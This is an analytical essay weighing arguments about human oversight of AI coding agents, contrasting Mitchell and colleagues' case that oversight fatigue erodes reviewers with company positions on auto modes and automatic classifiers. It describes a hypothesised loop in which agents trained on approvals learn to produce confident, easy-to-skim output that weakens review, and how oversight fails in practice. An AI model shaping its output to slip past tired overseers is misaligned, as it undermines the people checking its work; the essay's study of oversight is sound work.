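Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they blame the design of agents as well as human limits. Agents, they say, produce more material than people can read and require the same person to pursue a goal and supervise the system. People respond by approving out of habit, and delegating the work erodes the skills they need to judge it.

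They also describe a possible feedback loop. If companies train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Agents will then produce more of these, making careful oversight even harder. This is plausible, but they present no evidence that it has happened. Much of their evidence for lost skills comes from chat assistants and older automation, and many of their remedies are untested with agents.

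Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines is a poor guide to how they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent acts. Anthropic's usage data does suggest some adaptation, since experienced users interrupt more often, but it doesn't show that they catch a larger share of errors. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better displays won't solve the problem, because no display can fix tiredness or a lack of expertise.

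The opposing view is that people should stop checking routine steps, because requiring those checks can reduce safety. Trębacz and colleagues observe that frequent prompts lead some users to turn off all restrictions, others to write rules that allow too much, and others to approve commands they don't understand. OpenAI says it aims to let developers move quickly on low-risk actions while making higher-risk ones explicit. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more code changes. These users may already have been more productive, and both companies benefit when agents run for longer.

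The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Both recommend limits on what agents may do, automatic checks, and saving human attention for decisions that need judgement. They differ mainly over how to use the time this saves. The companies present it as a gain in output, while Mitchell and colleagues want employers to use some of it for breaks, training and practice, and to remove productivity targets that discourage careful review.

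For single commands, the evidence supports the companies' use of automatic checks. People catch few dangerous commands among many harmless ones, and Anthropic's classifier caught 89% of them while its testers caught 13.6%. But that comparison doesn't show how people perform after months of rarely being asked to check a command. It is also of little help with errors that depend on what the user wanted, because an automatic check may have no way to recognise them.

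Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers use. To follow this advice, people have to know beforehand which runs are high-stakes. The developer in the example run would probably have thought the advice didn't apply, because they had asked the agent to work on a test copy.
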